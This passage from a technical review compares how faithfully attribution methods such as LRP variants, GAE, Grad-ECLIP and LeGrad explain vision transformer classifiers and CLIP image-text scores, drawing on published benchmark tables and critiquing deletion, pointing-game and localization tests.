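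*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports different results. It proposes a class activation method called BiCAM and compares it with an earlier one, AGCAM, and with LRP and attention rollout. The test zeroes the 196 patches one by one and averages the results over five random seeds.

| Method | ImageNet: least relevant first | ImageNet: most relevant first | ImageNet: difference | VOC, two classes: difference |
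|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

LRP beats attention rollout here too, but both class activation methods beat LRP. The baseline is labelled only "LRP", with no variant specified. If it uses the ε-rule, ranking just below a good gradient-based method is consistent with Achtibat and colleagues' finding that CP-LRP and GAE perform about equally well. If it uses a well-tuned γ-rule, the result contradicts theirs.

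The ImageNet columns also show why a single deletion curve can mislead. AGCAM does slightly better than BiCAM when the most relevant patches are removed first, and BiCAM leads overall only because it is better at identifying irrelevant patches.

Subtracting one area from the other converts the PA-LRP results reported earlier to the same measure. For the predicted class, AttnLRP scores 41.0, 40.2 and 41.4 on the Tiny, Small and Base sizes of DeiT, and PA-LRP scores 46.5, 44.4 and 45.1. PA-LRP's ranking is better by 3.7 to 5.5 points, though not necessarily because it assigns relevance to position embeddings.

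Neither Lee and Millan Arias nor *What Helps—and What Hurts* compares GAE with a version of LRP known to use a tuned γ-rule. The evidence for the large gap between GAE (2.60) and CP-LRP (6.06) therefore still comes from one paper, which also proposed using the γ-rule in this way.

### A benchmark that finds no difference

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16 because the method's published attention rules don't cover the other architectures. Its faithfulness correlation was −0.009, which is no better than chance. The other methods were also no better than chance, and all scores across all models lay between −0.072 and 0.085.

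Faithfulness correlation measures how well the relevance of randomly chosen pixels matches the change in the model's output when those pixels are altered. The benchmark changed 224 features at a time and repeated this 20 times per image. If each feature is one pixel, every trial altered less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 photograph. Such small, scattered changes may barely affect the classifier's output, leaving little variation to compare with relevance. Scores varied by about 0.22 to 0.25 between images, far more than average scores varied between methods. A statistical test on the eleven methods that ran on every model found no evidence of a difference between them (p = 0.57).

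The benchmark's second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 features per step. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored −0.025, above gradient times input (−0.083) and attention rollout (−0.120) but below integrated gradients (0.016) and occlusion (0.079). The differences between methods on this measure were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and the authors call the result inconclusive.

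Two features of the set-up may have weakened AttnLRP's results. First, the benchmark took the absolute value of every map, so a patch with a relevance of −3 counted as much as one with 3. Removing the negative patch should raise the score and removing the positive one should lower it, so a faithful map loses this information without its signs. Second, the benchmark paper describes AttnLRP with the ε-rule in the linear projections of the attention block. Achtibat and colleagues also use the ε-rule there, but if the benchmark also used it in the feed-forward layers, it tested AttnLRP without the γ-rule.

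In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues argue more broadly that modern vision transformers often keep their prediction when an important region is masked, which makes scores from masking tests indistinguishable from noise. Their evidence supports this for faithfulness correlation, but not for tests that remove patches cumulatively, since Achtibat and colleagues' scores on those range from about 0 to 6.19 with margins of a few hundredths.

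They instead propose checking both conservation and agreement with Shapley values estimated for image segments. Estimating these values still requires removing segments, so this approach also depends on what replaces them.

### Finding the object is a different test

Some benchmarks test whether a map highlights the object in the photograph. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if the pixel it scores as most relevant falls inside a box around the object. The table below lists the success rates that *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports for ViT-B/16, alongside Achtibat and colleagues' faithfulness scores.

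| Method | Pointing game | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.19 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 1.31 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.01 |

SmoothGrad finds the object slightly more often than AttnLRP does in the pointing game, but its ranking was no better than random in the deletion tests. Part of this mismatch comes from the implementations, since the pointing game used absolute values and its Grad-CAM works on token embeddings instead of the last attention map. The two tests also measure different things, and the pointing game counts a faithful map as a miss if the classifier relies mainly on the object's surroundings.

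The pointing game is also easy to pass. The bounding boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so even a random point usually lands inside. Nishankar and colleagues report in the HiLRP paper that using the same central blob for every image scores at the top of the scale on datasets of large, centred objects.

They also found that a map can pass this test after its relevance has collapsed. On five hierarchical transformers (CLIP's image encoder is not hierarchical), extending AttnLRP without new rules reduced the relevance to exactly zero deep in the network or inflated it severalfold. The maps still located objects well, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point.

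Rankings on the pointing game also changed between architectures. Across the eight classifiers in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the rank correlation between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. That benchmark varied the architecture but kept the task fixed. CLIP's image encoder keeps the ViT-B/16 architecture but replaces the class logit with a cosine similarity, and none of these classifier tests covers that change.

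## Faithfulness tests on CLIP image-text scores

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares AttnLRP or CP-LRP with GAE, Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP on CLIP's image-text scores. Most tests on CLIP compare attention and gradient methods with each other. Tests that include LRP either use a class logit as the score or measure overlap with an object's outline. It is therefore unknown whether LRP ranks the same against other methods on CLIP as it does on ImageNet classifiers, though there is a partial answer for some of the other methods.

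### LRP on a CLIP encoder turned classifier

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) came closest to the missing comparison in *LibraGrad*. One of their models was CLIP's Huge vision transformer, fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. Its score is a class logit, as in the earlier ImageNet tests, but the encoder first learned from image-text pairs. They removed parts of 1,000 photographs, most relevant first, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A higher number means a faster fall.

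A random order scored 28.0, CP-LRP 34.4, AttnLRP 46.7 and GAE 51.0. In Achtibat and colleagues' test, both LRP versions with the γ-rule scored more than twice as high as GAE. CLIP's training probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the three methods ranked the same way on a non-CLIP Large vision transformer (33.2, 41.8 and 51.8). A more likely cause is the rule used in the linear layers. If the LRP baselines used the ε-rule there, they lacked the γ-rule, which brought most of the gain in the earlier test.

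The proposal in *LibraGrad* is to correct the gradients by holding the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the GELU factor constant. These are the same constants that turn gradient times input into CP-LRP with the ε-rule. Mehri and colleagues then used the corrected gradients in existing methods, with these results on the CLIP encoder:

| Method | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
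|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| Grad-CAM (a variant) | 33.0 | 36.2 |
| GAE | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 37.6 | 61.1 |

FullGrad+ sums gradient times input over the activations of every layer and adds the contributions of the biases. Correcting the gradients helped all four methods, which is the best available evidence that a conservative backward pass improves maps of a CLIP encoder. It also helped GAE, whose map doesn't conserve the score even with corrected gradients. The best result came from summing over all layers, which counts the score many times. A map that conserved the score at the input alone did much worse.

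The result for CP-LRP is hard to interpret. Corrected gradient times input should match CP-LRP with the ε-rule except perhaps at the GELU activation function, yet it scored 43.1 and CP-LRP scored 34.4. The GELU is unlikely to account for the gap, because on EVA2-S, a smaller vision transformer, leaving out the GELU correction lowered the score of FullGrad+ by only 0.3%. Leaving out the layer normalization correction lowered it from 71.7 to 49.9, and leaving out the attention correction lowered it to 65.2. This agrees with Ali and colleagues' finding that the normalization rule matters more than the attention rule.

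Mehri and colleagues also measured the difference between the score and the sum of the map on 100 images. For the CLIP encoder, this error averaged 15.4 for CP-LRP and 2.9 for AttnLRP, although CP-LRP should lose less relevance. Biases may explain much of this. DecompX, an attention-based method that they also ran without biases, had an error of 16.7, while FullGrad with corrected gradients, which counts every bias, had 0.0. Gradient times input had an error of only 1.3, but this may only mean that the classifier's logits are small, because a map that sums to zero has an error as large as the score.

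For CLIP models with text prompts, such as "spoons and forks", *LibraGrad* shows example heatmaps without measuring their faithfulness.

### Gradient and attention methods on zero-shot classification

*Grad-ECLIP* tests its maps on image-text scores from CLIP ViT-B/16, using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and text that names the correct class. Each step deletes or inserts 0.5% of the pixels, and the test stops after 100 steps. The table gives the average top-1 accuracy over the steps.

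| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| GAE | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| Grad-ECLIP without its position weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 |
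| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare each patch's features with the text embedding and need no gradients. The baselines include no LRP method and no random order. A random order would probably score below zero because the test stops at half the pixels, so deletion averages over images that keep at least half of the photograph, and insertion averages over images that show at most half. The negative values for Grad-CAM and attention rollout therefore don't mean that these methods are worse than chance.

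The paper reports p < 0.001 for Grad-ECLIP's lead in the last column. This overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the 100 steps of a curve as independent measurements even though neighbouring steps show almost the same images. With 50,000 images, the lead is probably still real.

A more serious limitation is that the maps explain the cosine similarity, while the test measures accuracy. In the invented example of the dog and cat on a sofa, the sofa contributed 6 points to the score for each prompt. Removing it would lower the scores from 24.5 and 23 to 18.5 and 17, and CLIP would still choose "dog". A conserved map of the raw score correctly gives the sofa a quarter of the relevance, but ranking the sofa highly makes the map do worse on this test. A map of the difference between the two prompts' scores would suit a test of accuracy better. The choice of target could therefore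 affect LRP's results as much as the choice of rule.

*Grad-ECLIP* repeats the test on MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, where CLIP has to find the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. The values are again insertion minus deletion, for the top match.

| Method | Finding the image | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| CLIPSurgery | −0.037 | −0.061 |
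| GAE | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| Grad-ECLIP without its position weights | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.033 | 0.051 |

CLIPSurgery did better than GAE on ImageNet but does worse here. Grad-ECLIP's lead over GAE on captions depends on its rescaled position weights. Without them, it is slightly better than GAE at one task and slightly worse at the other.

### Does the ImageNet order carry over?

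Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, ran the same deletion test on two ViT-B/16 models: an ImageNet classifier and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Their method, also called LeGrad, computes a score from each layer's tokens and takes the gradient of that score with respect to each of the layer's attention weights. It then keeps the positive part and averages over heads, tokens and layers. Unlike GAE, it doesn't multiply the gradient by the attention weight.

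The maps show how relevant each pixel is to the correct class. The test removes up to 90% of the pixels and measures the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives the area when the least relevant pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first.

| Method | ImageNet classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| GAE | 39.0 | 31.6 |
| Attention rollout | 33.0 | 21.3 |
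| Raw attention | 21.5 | 26.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.0 | 22.4 |
| AttentionCAM | 8.0 | 5.6 |

LeGrad and GAE still rank highest, and AttentionCAM, which weights the last block's attention heads by their average gradients, still ranks lowest. Attention rollout drops from third place to fifth. GAE beats Grad-CAM on both models, as it did in Achtibat and colleagues' test, but its lead shrinks from 23 points to 9. Since even closely related methods change rank, the ImageNet results don't show how LRP would rank on CLIP.

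GAE's difference stays close to 30 across OpenCLIP model sizes from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, but Grad-CAM's falls to −15.3 on the largest, which is worse than a random order.

LeGrad did better with more layers on the two larger models tested, but on ViT-B/16 it did best with only a few. In *Grad-ECLIP*, adding up maps from all twelve blocks of ViT-B/16 instead of using only the last one lowered the COCO image-retrieval score from 0.033 to −0.147. Neither result shows whether LRP should stop at the last block, because LRP passes one amount of relevance from block to block instead of adding up separate maps.

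*LeGrad* included LRP among its baselines but tested its faithfulness only on the ImageNet classifier. Partial-LRP, an older version of LRP, scored 30.5, well below GAE. Transformer Attribution scored 38.7, almost the same as GAE.

### Measuring the similarity instead of accuracy

Baniecki and colleagues tested maps directly on the image-text similarity. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts an image into only 49 patches, and 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO. They masked patches and words together in order of importance and recorded the similarity. Their method, FIxLIP, assigns values to single patches and words and to pairs of them. It did better than the baselines, including Grad-ECLIP and XCLIP, a second-order method that assigns values only to patch-word pairs. FIxLIP also found parts of the input whose removal raised the similarity.

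The comparison favours FIxLIP, because FIxLIP fits its values to CLIP's scores for masked inputs and the test also masks inputs. A single FIxLIP explanation uses the scores for up to about two million combinations of masked images and texts, while a heatmap from one backward pass is computed without any scores for masked inputs.

A second test draws random masks, adds up the values of the parts that remain visible, and compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of CLIP's scores for the masked inputs. The methods from outside the paper reached a correlation of about 0.5. Unlike a deletion test, this one depends on the size of the values as well as their order. It would suit LRP, whose relevances are meant to be added up, but the paper doesn't include an LRP method.

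In a third test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and paired it with text naming one to four of the objects. A value counts as correct if it is positive between a word and its own object, or negative between a word and anything else. The table gives the share of the total that is correct, averaged over 500 inputs.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
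|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single parts | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The paper concludes that first-order methods, which give each part a single value, fail a basic check. But a heatmap with one positive value per patch uses the same value for every word. Even if it marked all the named objects perfectly, it would be right for only about half of the word-object combinations when there are two objects, and a quarter when there are four. GAE and Grad-ECLIP score close to these limits, so only the first column is very informative about the quality of their maps. BiLRP produces a separate value for each pair of word and patch, so it would be the natural LRP method to test here.

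*Grad-ECLIP* also reports a study in which 34 participants guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. The paper reports t = 1.904 and p = 0.032, which is the one-sided p-value for that t. Everyone saw the images without heatmaps first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### A modified GAE on CLIP ViT-B/32

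A more recent comparison covers only GAE. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, adds a correction to GAE using sparse autoencoders trained on the tokens inside the network. The method computes how strongly each learned feature is active in a patch and how much it affects the score, then uses both to strengthen or weaken that patch in the attention maps before multiplying the maps across layers.

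Sula tested the modified method on a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and on CLIP ViT-B/32, with chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural images. The method never did worse than GAE. Compared with GAE, it improved faithfulness correlation by 9.7% to 43.0% and pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, by 1.8% to 10.8%. It also improved SaCo, which checks whether groups of pixels with more relevance also have more effect on the output, by 10.5% to 34.8%.

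The ranges cover both models together, so they don't show how much the method gained on CLIP. They are also relative changes, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 would count as 40%. Still, the thesis shows that GAE can be improved without changing how it treats the backward pass. It doesn't show whether LRP would improve on GAE by as much.

### Text in the picture and other unexpected evidence

A faithful map of CLIP may highlight regions that have little to do with the named object. Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of images and found that CLIP's similarity between two images can depend on text in the pictures. Two photographs of different things could count as similar because both contain writing. This shows that CLIP can use details that a viewer might dismiss as background, but it doesn't test the LRP rules for vision transformers, because the study used CLIP's convolutional encoder.

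In one image-text score that Baniecki and colleagues examined, the strongest interaction their method found was between "doll" in the text and an image patch with the word "dollar" on it. They write that one could say the model is right for the wrong reasons. A heatmap that left out this patch would look more sensible but would hide how CLIP arrived at the score.

Dreyer and colleagues searched for such cases systematically, using components of the final CLS state instead of patches. Their sparse autoencoders had 30,000 components, with at most 64 active for each image. They compared the images that activated each component most strongly with class names from ImageNet-21k, then looked for components that were highly relevant to a score but fitted none of the expected labels. In several sizes of CLIP, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, they found hundreds of surprising components. Many were linked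 to words with several meanings, compound nouns, writing in the image or peculiarities of the dataset.

They also applied the method to a CLIP model for skin lesions and found that a classifier built on the image embeddings relied on background features. A map that marked only the lesion would therefore have been wrong. Correcting this reliance made the classifier more robust.

In the faithfulness tests described earlier, Dreyer and colleagues found activation times gradient more faithful than the Logit Lens, which measures how well a component's direction matches the text but not how active the component is in the image. But they traced relevance back only to the final CLS state, not through attention, so the comparison can't show whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is more faithful, or which patches a component responds to.

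### Highlighted background

Bousselham and colleagues found background highlighted in their own maps. Raw attention in OpenCLIP often put very high values on a few spots away from the object, and GAE had similar artifacts because it multiplies the gradients by the attention weights. GAE's map for "basket" was noisy and highlighted the basket only slightly. On SigLIP, which pools its patch tokens with an extra attention layer instead of a CLS token, every method they tested highlighted the same background regions regardless of the prompt.

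For SigLIP, they made a second map with the uninformative prompt "a photo of". Wherever this map exceeded 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, they set the original map to zero. This makes the maps cleaner, but it assumes that the removed regions are irrelevant.

That assumption may be correct. GAE can mark a patch of lawn behind a dog even if the lawn's net contribution is zero, because it drops the negative values in each head. A map from the last block can also highlight the lawn when the lawn's token holds content copied from the dog. A method that traced relevance back to the input could assign that relevance to the dog.

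CLIP may also use the lawn itself. The lawn could raise the score for every prompt, as the sofa did in the earlier example, or for the dog prompt in particular. Subtracting the map for a neutral prompt removes the shared effect and keeps the evidence specific to the dog prompt, while setting the region to zero removes both.

### Why an object mask can't settle the matter

Many benchmarks measure how well a heatmap overlaps with the outline of the named object. *LeGrad* includes the only LRP results of this kind on image-text scores. On ImageNet images with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the average overlap was 33.6% for LRP, 40.7% for Partial-LRP, 47.5% for GAE and 58.7% for LeGrad. Neither LRP baseline is AttnLRP or CP-LRP, and overlap does not measure whether the maps predict changes in CLIP's score.

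The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they do for TextSpan, another baseline in *LeGrad*. TextSpan compares intermediate features of the image with the direction of the text embedding. On OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, it scored 38.6 in the deletion test, slightly more than LeGrad's 38.3. But in a localization test on OpenImagesV7, a dataset with thousands of kinds of objects, it scored only 9.4, while LeGrad scored 48.4. The localization test turned each heatmap into an outline by cutting it off at half its maximum, so a map with a few strong peaks covers little of the object, even if it ranks the patches well.

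*Grad-ECLIP* likewise warns that localization doesn't measure faithfulness. In its ImageNet results, the highest point of the map fell on the object in 89% of cases for Grad-ECLIP, 47% for GAE and 40% for MaskCLIP, but MaskCLIP did better than GAE on insertion minus deletion.

Changing the background and rerunning CLIP can distinguish an error in the map from a model that uses the background, which an object mask can't do because it is the same in both cases. Suppose map A assigns all 24.5 points of the score for "a photo of a dog" to the dog, while map B assigns 6 of them to the lawn. The table shows three invented results of replacing the lawn.

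| Fall in the dog score | Fall in the cat score | Role of the lawn | More accurate map of the dog score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | CLIP doesn't use it | A |
| 6 | 6 | It supports both prompts | B |
| 6 | 1 | It is mainly evidence for a dog | B |

Map A overlaps better with the outline of the dog in all three cases. Recording the score for a second prompt distinguishes the second case from the third. A map of the difference between the dog and cat scores should assign the lawn 0 in the second case and 5 in the third.

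Replacing the lawn with another plausible background, such as a beach, makes a better comparison than replacing it with a grey rectangle, although CLIP may respond to the beach as well. Removing the lawn can also fail to reveal its effect when the dog alone is enough for a high score, so it helps to test the lawn without the dog too. If the score for "dog" is then well above its score for a blank image, and the score for "cat" isn't, CLIP uses the lawn as evidence for a dog.
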